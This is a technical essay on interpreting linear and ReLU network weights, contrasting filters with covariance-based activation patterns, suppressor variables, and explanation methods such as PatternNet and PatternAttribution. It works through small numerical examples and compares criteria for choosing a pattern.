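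To prove this, write the noise as x − A ŝ. Setting its covariance with ŝ to zero gives C W − A Σ = 0, and multiplying on the right by Σ^-1 gives A = C W Σ^-1. For a single neuron, Σ is the scalar var(y) = w^T C w, so A reduces to C w/(w^T C w). The noise in the theorem is our residual, so Haufe and colleagues assumed the condition that Kindermans and colleagues later turned into a score.

With several outputs, the constraint w^T a = 1 becomes W^T A = I, so each filter returns 1 for its own pattern and 0 for the other patterns. When the outputs are correlated, a neuron's pattern depends on which other outputs we include. Suppose two inputs each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and each of two neurons copies one of them. Analysed together, the neurons have the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1). Analysed alone, the first neuron has the pattern (1, 0.5), because the second input partly follows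 the first. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) used the single-neuron formula throughout a network and described the independence of the neurons as a simplifying assumption.

The theorem can also be interpreted as a regression. Haufe and colleagues credit Parra and colleagues with proposing in 2005 to look for the patterns that give the best least-squares reconstruction of the inputs from the outputs. The solution is again C W Σ^-1. Training a linear neuron usually means regressing the target on the inputs, but to find its pattern we regress each input on the output. In the two-input example, regressing y + e on y gives a slope of 1 and regressing e on y gives a slope of 0, so the pattern is (1, 0).

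The usual way to go from the outputs W^T x back to x is the Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse, which generalises the matrix inverse to matrices that have none. For a single filter, the pseudoinverse is w/(w^T w), the pattern of the w²-rule. It is the shortest vector that satisfies the output constraint, and it depends only on the filter, whereas Haufe's pattern also depends on how the inputs vary together. With as many factors as inputs, W is square and invertible, nothing remains for the noise term, and both methods give the ordinary inverse. With fewer factors, they generally differ. In the two-input example, the pseudoinverse gives (0.5, −0.5), with rho = 0.55.

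### The two-channel classifier

The theorem resolves the example in which linear discriminant analysis puts twice as much weight on the channel without class information. The two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Within each class, channel 1 has variance 1.02, channel 2 has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference between the class means, (3, 0), by the inverse of this covariance matrix, which gives weights proportional to (1, 2).

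The large weight on channel 2 is useful because the noise in the two channels tends to move in opposite directions. Channel 1 alone has a noise variance of 1.02. Adding twice channel 2 lowers it to 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42 without changing the distance between the class means.

For the pattern we need the covariance over all the data, with both classes pooled. If the classes are equally common, the gap between their means raises the variance of channel 1 to 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27 and leaves the other entries unchanged. With w = (1, 2),

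C w = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0),

and w^T C w = 2.67, so a = (1, 0). The second entry is exactly zero, because the amount of channel 2 that the classifier adds is just enough to make its output uncorrelated with channel 2. The residual is (−2 x_2, x_2). It consists only of channel 2, which has the same mean in both classes. If we use the filter's own direction instead, scaled to (0.2, 0.4) to satisfy the output constraint, rho falls to about 0.14.

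Many newer explanation methods fail on examples of this kind. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived formulas for a range of popular methods on a similar two-dimensional problem, and most of these methods gave the suppressor variable non-zero importance when the noise was correlated. By contrast, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) notes that, in its own suppressor example, the estimate C w converges to the direction of the true pattern as the amount of data grows.

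For this classifier, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the class means, because the pattern formula multiplies the filter by the covariance matrix, which cancels the inverse covariance in the filter. If ordinary least squares produced the filter, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each input with the target. We can calculate either pattern one channel at a time without training a model. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that in these cases the multivariate model improves the prediction but adds nothing to the interpretation.

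The shortcut fails for models that use regularisation (a penalty on the weights, which helps when data are scarce) or a different training loss. It also requires a known target, so if we have only a filter and the values it extracts, we need the general formula.

### How well the patterns did in tests

Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on their simulated grid of 64 channels. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 measurements each, made up of 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise. They then correlated each estimated map with the true signal pattern. The filters of three versions of logistic regression, a common linear classifier, reached correlations of 0.44 (without regularisation), 0.65 and 0.76. Converting the filters to patterns raised all three correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99, even though the filters looked very different.

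Each channel's covariance with the class label did equally well, as expected from the least-squares result. Each channel's correlation with the label did worse, at 0.87. The distractor raised the variance of the channels in the corner of the grid where it overlapped with the signal, which lowered their correlations even though the signal was as strong there as elsewhere.

These data followed a linear forward model with separately generated signal and distractor, which is the situation the formula is designed for. Real recordings are a harder test because the true pattern is unknown, but the physics of electroencephalography (EEG) provides a partial check. Electrical activity at one spot in the brain spreads through the head and produces a smooth pattern of voltages on the scalp. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from a 59-electrode recording of one relaxed person, then looked for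 the single brain source that best explained each rhythm's pattern and the one that best explained its filter. The best-fitting sources matched the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the filters with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56.

This is good evidence that the patterns reflect how the signals reached the electrodes. It does not help decide between Haufe's formula and the pseudoinverse, because the two agree when a method extracts as many factors as there are channels, as this one did.

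### When the filter already points along the pattern

It is safe to interpret the weights directly when the filter and the pattern have the same direction. By the formula, this happens exactly when C w is a multiple of w, which means that w is an eigenvector of the input covariance matrix. There are three situations in which this holds.

If all inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, and every filter points in the same direction as its pattern. Haufe and colleagues mention only that the inputs must be uncorrelated. If uncorrelated inputs have unequal variances, the pattern still has the same signs and zeros as the filter, but each weight is multiplied by the variance of its input, so the relative sizes change.

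The directions can also agree when the inputs are correlated, as in the cases already described, where the distractors are perpendicular to the signal or every input has independent noise of equal strength.

The pattern for the filter (1, −1) depends on the data. For inputs (y + e, e), it is (1, 0). If the two inputs are instead independent and have equal variance, the output has a positive covariance with the first and an equally large negative covariance with the second, so the pattern is (0.5, −0.5). This pattern scored 0.55 on the original data but scores 1 here. The pseudoinverse gives (0.5, −0.5) for both data sets, so it is right only for the second.

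We can also calculate a filter from a known pattern, since w is proportional to C^-1 a. In the two-input example, C^-1 (1, 0) is (1, −1), the original filter. *Bayesian Inference of Psychometric Variables From Brain and Behavior* (2026) uses this formula for EEG recordings. It models the contrast in brain activity as a pattern, then derives the weights that pick up this contrast and suppress the noise in the data.

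### What uniqueness does not promise

Haufe and colleagues prove that a given set of filters has one corresponding forward model. In their third remark on the theorem, they warn that this does not make the decomposition of the data unique. Different filters extract different factors, and each set of factors has its own patterns. Whether these patterns describe anything real depends on how well the filters extract the quantity of interest.

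Suppose that someone trains a model on inputs (y + e, e) with a strong preference for few non-zero weights and obtains the filter (1, 0). The output is now y + e, and the formula gives

a = (2, 1)/2 = (1, 0.5).

The residual is (0, (e − y)/2), which has zero covariance with y + e, so rho is 1. But the pattern has a non-zero entry for the second input, which contains no trace of y. The filter ignores this input, so a sparse filter does not imply a sparse pattern. The formula is correct about this neuron, whose output is correlated with the second input because both contain e. It is wrong only if we interpret the pattern as that of y. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking how accurately a model predicts its target before interpreting its pattern.

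The assumption about the noise can also not match the process that produced the data. Suppose the filter is again (1, −1) and recovers y perfectly, but the nuisance happens to have a correlation of 0.3 with y. The covariances of the inputs with y are then 1.3 and 0.3, so the pattern is (1.3, 0.3). The formula counts as signal the part of the nuisance that we can linearly predict from y. That is reasonable if signal means whatever varies with y in the data, but not if it means whatever y causes.

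*Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) applies the formula to models of bone strength and states this limit explicitly. The pattern is an association with the model's fitted score and should not be interpreted as a causal effect or as the gradient with respect to the bone's shape.

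## What the residual criterion leaves open, and the rival criteria

The residual criterion selects a single pattern only if we restrict ourselves to estimators with one fixed direction. As Kindermans and colleagues note, a covariance is only a summary of the data, so more than one estimator can satisfy cov[x, y] = cov[S(x), y], including some that would make very poor explanations.

### Estimators that keep the noise

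The identity estimator, S(x) = x, leaves a residual of zero for every input, so the residual has no covariance with anything and the condition holds trivially. Rho is undefined here, because the correlation divides by the residual's standard deviation, which is zero. But a regression of y on a column of zeros explains none of y's variance, and if we count that as a correlation of zero, the identity estimator gets the perfect score of 1. For the input (4, 3), it returns the attribution (4, −3). The fixed pattern (4, 3) gives the same attribution for this input but scored 0.05.

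This might look like a technicality about dividing by zero. Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt showed in *Learning Explanations from Language Data* that it is not. Their estimator adds m times the distractor to the true signal:

S_m(x) = s + m d, with residual x − S_m(x) = (1 − m) d.

Since w^T d = 0, the neuron returns the correct output for S_m(x), and since d is uncorrelated with y, the score is 1 for every m except m = 1, which is again the identity. With m = 10, the input (4, 3) has the estimated signal (1, 0) + 10 (3, 3) = (31, 30) and the attribution (31, −30). The residual (−27, −27) is pure noise, as the criterion requires, but so is almost all of the estimated signal.

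We can build such an estimator without knowing the true signal. Given the pattern a, we can compute S_m(x) = a y + m (x − a y), one of the compromises that add part of the residual back to the signal.

For a general linear estimator S(x) = Bx, the output constraint requires w^T B = w^T, and zero covariance between the residual and y requires B a = a. So I − B must give zero when multiplied by w^T on the left or by a on the right, which leaves (D − 1)² free numbers. With two inputs, the only free number is m, so the linear estimators that meet both conditions are exactly the S_m. For a colour image with 150,528 inputs, there are more than 22 billion free numbers.

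Outside the rank-one class, the criterion also no longer implies the output constraint. In the two-input example, where x = (y + e, e), the estimator S(x) = (y, e) leaves the residual (e, 0) and scores 1, but applying the neuron to S(x) gives y − e instead of y.

### An amendment that changes nothing

Harbecke and colleagues proposed a new score:

rho'(S) = max_v1 corr(w^T x, v1^T S(x)) − max_v2 corr(w^T x, v2^T (x − S(x))).

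The second term is the one from rho. They intended the first term to measure how much noise is left in the estimated signal, and left testing existing estimators to future research.

The new score, rho', does not exclude the paper's own counterexample, S_m. Any estimator that satisfies the output constraint has w^T S(x) = y, so setting v1 = w makes the correlation in the first term 1, the highest possible value. The first term is then 1 for every such estimator, and rho' equals rho. S_m gets a perfect score under both, however large m is.

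However, a regression of y on S(x) can subtract the noise from the estimate, just as the neuron subtracts it from the input. The first term therefore falls below 1 only if we cannot recover all of y from the estimate. For example, this term lowers the score of S(x) = 0 from 0 to −1, but the output constraint already rules out that estimator.

To detect noise in the estimate, we have to run the regression the other way and see how much of S(x) we can predict from y. If y and e are independent with variance 1, the entries of S_m(x) are y + m e and m e, and their variances add up to 1 + 2m², of which y contributes 1. The predictable share is 100% for m = 0, a third for the identity and about half a percent for m = 10.

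### Two restrictions that do work

One possible repair, based on the same sum, is to choose the estimator with the least total variance (the sum of the variances of the entries of S(x)) among all those that satisfy the covariance condition.

Minimizing total variance selects the pattern even if we allow nonlinear estimators. Let a = cov[x, y]/var(y), and write any estimator that satisfies the condition as S(x) = a y + r(x). S(x) and a y have the same covariance with y, so r(x) has zero covariance with y. The total variance of S(x) is then ‖a‖² var(y) plus the total variance of r(x), and it is smallest when r(x) is constant. If all quantities have mean zero, that constant is zero and S(x) = a y. For S_m, r(x) is m d. If s and d are uncorrelated, the total variance of S_m is that of s plus m² times that of d, so m = 0 minimizes it. If they are correlated, the total variance also contains a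 term proportional to m, and a nonzero m can make it smaller.

Restricting the estimator to rank one works more directly. A rank-one estimator returns the same signal for any two inputs with the same output. S_m does not do this unless m = 0, because the distractor can differ between the two inputs. The identity estimator fails for the same reason.

Both repairs add an assumption to the residual criterion. Kindermans and colleagues justify theirs by arguing that a linear neuron can only extract linear signals, so the signal should depend linearly on y. The least-variance rule in effect assumes that the signal should contain nothing that the covariance condition doesn't require. I find that hard to object to, but it only works together with the covariance condition. Minimising the total variance subject to the output constraint alone gives the filter direction (0.5, −0.5), whose total variance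 is 0.5, compared with 1 for the true signal.

### Dependence without correlation

A linear neuron can also receive inputs that depend on y in a nonlinear way. Let y be standard normal and

x = (y, y² − 1), with w = (1, 0).

The second input has zero covariance with y, because y³ averages to zero. The pattern is (1, 0), the residual is (0, y² − 1), and rho is 1. But the residual still determines y except for its sign. For example, if the residual is (0, 3), y is either 2 or −2.

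Replacing the linear regression in rho with a more flexible one would not expose this. Positive and negative values of y are equally likely for any given residual, so the best prediction of y from the residual is always zero. We would need a general measure of dependence, such as mutual information. A flexible regression does help in other cases. With x = (y, y³ − 3y), the second input again has zero covariance with y, but a second entry of 18 is possible only if y = 3.

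A natural remedy is to replace the straight line a y with the average input at each value of y, S(x) = E[x | y]. In the example with y² − 1, this gives the curve (y, y² − 1), so the whole input counts as signal, with no residual. The output constraint still holds, because every input in the average has output y and the neuron is linear. For jointly normal data, the average follows a straight line, which gives the usual pattern. Kindermans and colleagues' two-component estimator is a partial version of this, with separate patterns for positive and negative outputs.

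Even the average input at each y doesn't capture everything about how the input depends on y. If x = (y, y e), with e independent of y and of mean zero, that average is (y, 0). The residual is (0, y e), which tends to be larger when y is far from zero. Whether that spread is part of the signal depends on how we define "signal".

The limits of a global covariance are more serious for nonlinear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with inputs (s_1 + d, s_2 − d, d) and the label sign(s_1 s_2), where s_1, s_2 and d are independent normal variables with mean zero. The third input is a suppressor. Each input has zero covariance with the label, so a single pattern for the whole data set would be zero everywhere, even though s_1 and s_2 determine the label.

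Explaining the model near one input can make the suppressor, x_3, look important again. The best classifier takes the sign of (x_1 − x_3)(x_2 + x_3). If we call these factors s_1 and s_2, the slope of their product with respect to x_3 is s_1 − s_2, which is rarely zero. At s_1 = 1 and s_2 = 2 the gradient is (2, 1, −1), so a method that interprets local weights assigns x_3 as much importance as x_2. The PatternLocal method converts the local weights into a local pattern, which gives x_3 zero importance in this example.

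### A distractor that moves with the signal

A nuisance with a correlation of 0.3 with y turned the pattern (1, 0) into (1.3, 0.3). In general, if the covariance of e with y is c times the variance of y, the pattern for the inputs (y + e, e) is

a = (1 + c, c), with attribution (1 + c, −c) y.

The criterion even scores the original signal direction, (1, 0), lower than (1.3, 0.3). If c = 0.3 and y and e both have variance 1, the pattern (1, 0) leaves the residual (e, e), whose correlation with y is 0.3. It therefore scores 0.7, while (1.3, 0.3) scores 1.

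Collecting more data would not help. We can split the nuisance into e = c y + e', where e' is uncorrelated with y, and rewrite the inputs as

x = (1, 0) y + (1, 1) e = (1 + c, c) y + (1, 1) e'.

The two descriptions produce identical data. In one, y enters only the first input and the nuisance happens to vary with y. In the other, y enters both inputs and the nuisance is unrelated to it. No statistic of x and y can distinguish them, so we would need an experiment that changes y or e, or outside knowledge of how the data arose.

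I hesitate to call the pattern wrong here because of the case c = −1, where the inputs are (e', e' − y) and the pattern is (0, −1). The nuisance cancels the y that was put into the first input, so y is measurable only in the second, as the pattern correctly shows.

### What the rivals select

Other criteria avoid the covariance condition. The table applies them to the two-input example, where y and e are independent normal variables with variance 1. All valid patterns have the form (1 + t, t), and the true one has t = 0.

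| Criterion | Selected patterns | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| Residual criterion with one fixed direction | (1, 0) | Filter and covariances |
| Smallest norm | (0.5, −0.5) | Filter |
| Fewest non-zero entries | (1, 0) or (0, −1) | Filter |
| Smallest sum of absolute entries | Every t from −1 to 0 | Filter |
| Most probable input with output 1 | (1, 0) | Filter and distribution |
| Zero for inputs unrelated to y | (1, 0) | Filter and associations |
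| Invariance to a constant input shift | Every t | Explanations before and after the shift |
| Root point in the same linear region | Every t, and the identity | Regions of the network |

Choosing the valid pattern with the smallest norm gives the filter direction, as in the w²-rule, but the result depends on the units of measurement. If we record the second input in units half as large, its values double, its weight becomes −0.5 and the smallest valid pattern is (0.8, −0.4), which is (0.8, −0.2) in the old units. The second input's share of the output falls from 50% to 20%, although only the units have changed. The pattern computed from the covariances converts correctly under any change of units.

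Sparsity does not identify the true signal here, even though that signal is in one input only. A single non-zero entry a_i = 1/w_i satisfies the output constraint for any input with a non-zero weight, so minimising the number of non-zero entries leaves all these inputs tied. Minimising the sum of absolute entries selects the input with the largest weight, which for the classifier with weights (1, 2) is the channel without any class information.

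Sparsity is more useful as an addition to the regression of the inputs on the output. Haufe and colleagues suggest penalizing the absolute values of the pattern's entries if we believe that the signal reaches only a few channels. For one neuron, the penalty moves every entry towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.3, the pattern (1.3, 0.3) from the correlated distractor becomes (1, 0), which is the original signal direction. A different amount would not give exactly (1, 0), and the belief that the signal is sparse has to come from outside the data.

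Choosing the most probable input with output 1 is intuitive, because it shows a typical example of what the neuron detects. For normal data with mean zero, this input always matches the covariance pattern, but for other data it may not. For example, if e follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, shifted to have mean zero, its most probable value is −1, the lower end of its range. The most probable input with output 1 is then (0, −1), while the covariance pattern is still (1, 0).

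In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues judge methods by a statistical association property, under which an input may receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the target. This fixes t = 0 in the example. In general, the property restricts only which entries may be non-zero, so when several inputs contain signal, it does not determine the relative sizes of their entries. It also permits importance for the second input if the distractor covaries with y.

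### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed a criterion they call input invariance, which can be tested without knowing the signal. The test adds a constant vector m to every input and subtracts w^T m from the neuron's offset to compensate. The weights and outputs stay the same, so the explanation should too.

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" compares two networks that classify the same handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. The first, which has three layers of 1,024 neurons, was trained on pixel values from 0 to 1, and the second was built for values from −1 to 0. The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet, which back-projects with covariance patterns at every layer, each produced the same picture for both networks. Gradient times input and LRP each produced different pictures for the two networks.

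Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference image to the input, failed with an all-zero reference. It passed with a black reference, because black is defined as the lowest pixel value and so moves with the shift, but it failed with that reference when the added constant was a picture of a checkered box. Deep Taylor decomposition with root points from the covariance pattern passed with both shifts.

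For a linear neuron, shifting the input by m changes the identity's attribution to w ⊙ (x + m), so we can produce any attribution by choosing m. For example, the shift (−4, −13) moves the input (4, 3) to (0, −10). The offset becomes −9, which keeps the output at 1, but the attribution becomes (0, 10). Kindermans and colleagues built such a shift from a drawing of a cat to force a chosen attribution onto a digit.

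This is good evidence against the uncentred identity. It does not help us choose t, because a fixed pattern uses the input only through y, and y doesn't change. It also doesn't rule out the centred identity, S(x) = x − E[x], which passes even though it still contains the distractor. The paper recommends normalising the data as a way for some methods to pass the test.

Requiring the root point to lie in the same linear region as the input narrows the choice even less here, because all root points of a single neuron meet the requirement. A linear neuron has only one region. If a ReLU follows, the inputs with positive output form one region and the root points lie on its boundary, where deep Taylor decomposition takes the slope from the positive side, as Sixt and Landgraf describe. In a deep network the requirement excludes many root points, but it tests whether the Taylor expansion is valid,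 not whether the root point is the distractor.

### Choosing a pattern is choosing a metric

The smallest-norm rule and the covariance pattern are closer relatives than the table suggests. Montavon and colleagues wrote that a good root point lies near the input "under some distance metric", and then used ordinary distance. Suppose we leave the metric open. Let M be a symmetric positive-definite matrix, which means that v^T M v is positive for every non-zero v, and use v^T M v as the squared length of v. The shortest valid pattern is then

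a = M^-1 w / (w^T M^-1 w).

To prove this, note first that w^T a = 1. Any other valid pattern is a + u with w^T u = 0, and its squared length is

a^T M a + 2 u^T M a + u^T M u.

M a is a multiple of w, so the middle term is zero. The last term is positive unless u = 0, so a is the shortest.

With M = I, we get the filter direction w/(w^T w). With M = C^-1, the inverse of the input covariance matrix, we get the covariance pattern C w/(w^T C w). The length defined by C^-1, called the Mahalanobis distance, measures a movement relative to how much the data vary in that direction. For the input (4, 3), the nearest root point is (3.5, 3.5) in ordinary distance and (3, 3), the true distractor, in Mahalanobis distance. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the input is 1 for (3, 3) and 1.25 for (3.5, 3.5).

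The converse also holds: every valid pattern is the shortest one in some metric. Given any a with w^T a = 1, define the squared length of v as

v^T M v = (w^T v)² + ‖v − a w^T v‖².

This is the square of the neuron's output for v plus the ordinary squared length of the residual that the estimator a w^T leaves. Both terms are zero only if v = 0, so M is positive definite. Among vectors with output 1, the first term is always 1 and the second is zero only for v = a, so a is the shortest of these vectors under M.

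For example, the pattern (0, −1), which attributes everything to the wrong input, is the shortest in the metric (v_1 − v_2)² + 2v_1². This metric counts a change in the first input as large unless the second changes with it. Several metrics can share a shortest pattern, because the only condition is that M a is a multiple of w.

The output constraint leaves us to choose a metric, even if we do so implicitly. The projection a w^T is perpendicular in the corresponding metric, though it may look slanted. When a method's direction depends on the input, as the identity's does, the metric changes with the input too. People who compare concept directions inside language models face the same choice, because they have to choose an inner product.

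The matrix M^-1 is a possible covariance matrix, so every valid pattern would be the covariance pattern for some data set. Choosing the smallest norm gives the pattern that would be right if the inputs were uncorrelated and had equal variance. We can check that assumption against the data, which seems to me the best argument for C^-1 over I if the aim is to find the signal. This argument does not apply if the explanation is meant to be independent of the data.

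### Axioms in place of a metric

A different approach is to state the properties that every attribution should have and derive the consequences. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) examines three popular axioms. Completeness is conservation relative to a fixed baseline input x', so the shares add up to f(x) − f(x'). Sensitivity requires that an input that never affects the output get a share of zero. Linearity requires that the attribution of a sum of two models be the sum of their attributions, and that multiplying a model by a number multiply its attribution by the same number.

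For a linear neuron these axioms leave no freedom except the baseline. The term w_j x_j depends on one input only, so by sensitivity the other inputs get nothing, and by completeness input j gets w_j (x_j − x'_j). By linearity we can add up the terms, and the result is

w ⊙ (x − x').

With a baseline of zero, this is the identity estimator's attribution, (4, −3) for the input (4, 3). Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the result to smooth nonlinear models, where the attribution differs from gradient times input by an amount that depends on the model's curvature.

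The axioms give a unique attribution, but it credits the suppressor. A better baseline doesn't solve this, because the baseline has to be the same for every input. The baseline (3, 3) gives the correct attribution (1, 0) for the input (4, 3), but it gives (28, −27) for (31, 30), which has the same output.

The attribution from the covariance pattern satisfies completeness with a zero baseline, and sensitivity because a zero weight always gives a zero share, but it violates linearity. For the input (4, 3), the attribution is (4, 0) for the model x_1 and (0, −3) for the model −x_2. Linearity would require the attribution for their sum, x_1 − x_2, to be (4, −3), but it is (1, 0). I think this is the main point of disagreement, because given the other two axioms, linearity requires us to explain each weight without looking at the others, and a suppressor's weight makes sense only in combination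 with them.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity but drop completeness and sensitivity, which they consider too restrictive. They first assign an attribution to each model that outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. A weighted sum of these models can approximate any continuous model on a bounded range. Given linearity and a continuity condition, the continuous model's attribution for input j is then a weighted average (an integral) of its output. The weights, formally a measure, may be negative and may depend on j and x. In this framework, choosing an attribution method is equivalent to choosing these measures, much as choosing a back-projection is equivalent to choosing a metric.

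The choice of measure matters just as much. Several existing methods correspond to particular measures, and two of their formulas give different attributions in the two-input example. The first fixes input j at its actual value and averages the output over the other inputs as they occur in the whole data set. For (4, 3) this gives (4, −3) again. The second averages the output only over data points that share the value of input j. The average output is 2 among points with x_1 = 4 and 0 among points with x_2 = 3, so the attribution is (2, 0).

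The suppressor's share is now zero, but the shares violate both dropped axioms. They add up to 2 although the output is 1. For the model that outputs x_1 alone, the shares are (4, 3), so the second input gets a share of 3 because it is correlated with x_1, although the model ignores it.

To choose among measures, Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest optimising a quality score such as recall, the proportion of truly important inputs that the attribution finds. For linear models, they define the truly important inputs as those with large weights. In the two-input example, this definition makes the suppressor as important as the input with the signal, so giving the suppressor zero attribution counts as missing an important input.

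## From one neuron to a deep ReLU network

The criteria so far treat positive and negative values of y alike. In a deep network, the ReLU after a neuron removes negative values, so a negative y can be very inaccurate without affecting the network's output. The filter therefore only has to cancel the distractors that occur when y is positive. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that we cannot assume a single distractor for the whole data set.

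Suppose half of the inputs come from images with an object and have the form (z + e, e), where z is the strength of the object and e is a nuisance. The other half have the form (f, 3f), where f is unrelated to the object. The filter (1, −1) returns z for the first half and −2f for the second, which the ReLU turns into 0. The neuron detects the object perfectly, although its filter does not cancel f.

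Now let z and f be positive with mean 1 and variance 1, and let e be independent of z with mean zero. Applying the covariance formula to all inputs gives the pattern (−0.11, −1.11). Under this pattern, the second input accounts for 111% of the output. But whenever the neuron is active, the second input contains only the nuisance e, and the correct pattern is (1, 0).

### The two-component estimator

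Kindermans and colleagues' remedy is to use one pattern for positive outputs and another for the rest:

S(x) = a+ y if y > 0, and S(x) = a− y otherwise.

The second pattern keeps the residual from retaining information about whether the neuron was active, so it is useful even though the ReLU discards the negative values.

To derive the patterns, let π+ be the share of inputs with positive y, and let E+ and E− be averages over the inputs with positive y and over the others. The covariance of the inputs with y splits into two parts:

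cov[x, y] = π+ (E+[x y] − E+[x] E[y]) + (1 − π+) (E−[x y] − E−[x] E[y]).

The covariance of S(x) with y splits in the same way. The residual criterion requires the two covariances to be equal, and Kindermans and colleagues satisfy it by equating the positive parts with each other and the negative parts with each other. Substituting S(x) = a+ y into the positive part and solving for a+ gives

a+ = (E+[x y] − E+[x] E[y]) / (E+[y²] − E+[y] E[y]).

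The formula for a− is the same with E− in place of E+. Without a bias, the denominator equals w^T times the numerator, so w^T a+ = 1 and the output constraint holds. For the object detector, the formulas give a+ = (1, 0) and a− = (−0.5, −1.5). a− also makes sense, since multiplying it by −2f gives the input (f, 3f).

The estimator also captures part of the nonlinear dependence that the single pattern missed for x = (y, y² − 1), with w = (1, 0) and y standard normal. Here E[y] = 0, so a+ is just E+[x y] / E+[y²]. Over the positive half of the distribution, y averages 0.80, y² averages 1 and y³ averages 1.60. The second entry of a+ is therefore 1.60 − 0.80 = 0.80. By symmetry,

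a+ = (1, 0.80) and a− = (1, −0.80).

For y = 2, the input is (2, 3) and the estimated signal is (2, 1.60). For y = −2, the estimated signal is (−2, 1.60). The second entry now grows as y moves away from zero, as it does in the data, whereas the single pattern (1, 0) always sets it to zero.

### More choices inside the formula

The residual criterion requires only the sum of the positive and negative parts to match, not each part separately. In the example, every pair of patterns (1, c) and (1, −c) satisfies the criterion, because their second entries contribute opposite amounts to the covariance. The single pattern corresponds to c = 0 and the two-component estimator to c = 0.80, and both have a perfect rho of 1. With D inputs, the two patterns have 2(D − 1) free numbers after the output constraint, and the criterion removes D − 1 of them. That leaves D − 1, as many as a single pattern has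 under the output constraint alone.

The formula also depends on which mean of y we subtract. Kindermans and colleagues subtract the mean over all inputs, E[y]. Sixt and colleagues write the formula with the mean over the positive inputs, E+[y], which turns it into

a+ = C+ w / (w^T C+ w),

where C+ is the covariance matrix of the inputs for which the neuron is active. This looks like a small change, but in the last example it raises the second entry of a+ from 0.80 to 2.20.

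Neither version is always better. Kindermans and colleagues say that their estimator reduces to the linear one when the relation between input and output is linear, and therefore solves the two-input example. With E[y], this holds only if the nuisance has mean zero. If y is uniform between −1 and 1 and e has mean 1, the E[y] version gives a+ = (2.5, 1.5) and a− = (−0.5, −1.5) for the inputs (y + e, e). The errors cancel in the overall covariance, so rho is still 1. The E+[y] version returns the true pattern, (1, 0). Subtracting the mean of the inputs first would also fix this case, but this adds a step, and the inputs to later layers are ReLU outputs, whose means are above zero.

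The version with E+[y] fails if the second input is a switch that is 1 when y is positive and 0 otherwise. The switch is constant within the active cases and within the inactive ones, so both patterns are (1, 0), and the residual shows exactly whether the neuron was active, which the second pattern was supposed to prevent. In the version with E[y], the residual has zero covariance with y.

Results from a trained network give some evidence that the second pattern helps. Kindermans and colleagues fitted the estimators on half of the ImageNet training images, trained the regression for rho on the other half, and calculated rho on 50,000 validation images for the neurons of VGG-16. The filter direction removed some of the information from the residual in the first layer, but in higher layers it did little better than random directions. The single pattern and the two-component estimator performed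 about equally in all but one of the convolutional layers, where each neuron receives input from a small patch. In the dense layers, where each neuron receives every output of the layer below, the two-component estimator was best.

### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

A backward pass computes a network's gradient. It starts with a value at the chosen output neuron and moves down one layer at a time, multiplying by the transposed weight matrix at each linear layer and setting the values of inactive neurons to zero at each ReLU. PatternNet uses the same procedure but replaces each neuron's weights with that neuron's pattern. The result is an estimated signal, which we can display as an image in the original colours.

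PatternAttribution replaces the weights with the element-wise product w ⊙ a+ to produce an attribution, usually displayed as a heatmap. In deep Taylor decomposition, this amounts to searching for each neuron's root point along its pattern. In the code from *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019), PatternAttribution inherits everything from PatternNet except one short function, which multiplies the filters by the patterns before the backward pass uses them.

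Fitting the patterns for VGG-16 took three to four hours on four GPUs. After that, each explanation takes no more computation than one backward pass. In a test that removed the highest-ranked patches of an image first, PatternAttribution with two-component patterns also lowered the network's confidence fastest.

### Conservation across layers

Suppose neuron j has relevance r_j. PatternAttribution passes the vector w_j ⊙ a_j r_j to the neuron's inputs, and its entries add up to (w_j^T a_j) r_j = r_j. Total relevance therefore stays the same from one layer to the next if we ignore biases. This holds for any patterns that satisfy the output constraint w_j^T a_j = 1, so conservation cannot help choose between them in either a single neuron or a deep network.

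In PatternAttribution, a fixed pattern can send relevance to a neuron that is inactive for the current input, and the usual ReLU step in the backward pass then sets that relevance to zero. Conservation is therefore exact only if no relevance reaches inactive neurons. The z-rule avoids this loss because it multiplies by the actual activation, which is zero for an inactive neuron.

The back-projection for a neuron with n inputs has n − 1 free numbers, so the total grows quickly with the size of the network. In a small image classifier that Sixt and colleagues used, one dense layer connects 8,192 inputs to 1,024 neurons, so this layer alone has about 8.4 million free numbers.

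The choices in different layers also multiply. Suppose the first layer computes h_1 = x_1 − x_2 and h_2 = x_2, and the output is h_1 + h_2. As long as both hidden neurons are active, the output is x_1. Let the output neuron's pattern give the share p to h_1 and 1 − p to h_2, and let the pattern of h_1 be (1 + t, t). The first input then receives the share p (1 + t) of the output, and the second receives the rest. Each neuron satisfies its output constraint for any p and t, so p (1 + t) can be any number.

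The covariance patterns determine p and t, but the result may still be surprising. Let x = (y + e, e), where y and e are positive and independent with variance 1. Then h_1 = y and h_2 = e contribute equally to the variance of the output, so p = 0.5, and the pattern of h_1 has t = 0. For the input (4, 3), the output is 4 and PatternAttribution returns (2, 2). If we treated the whole network as one linear neuron with the filter (1, 0), the covariance pattern would give (4, 0), the same result as gradient times input.

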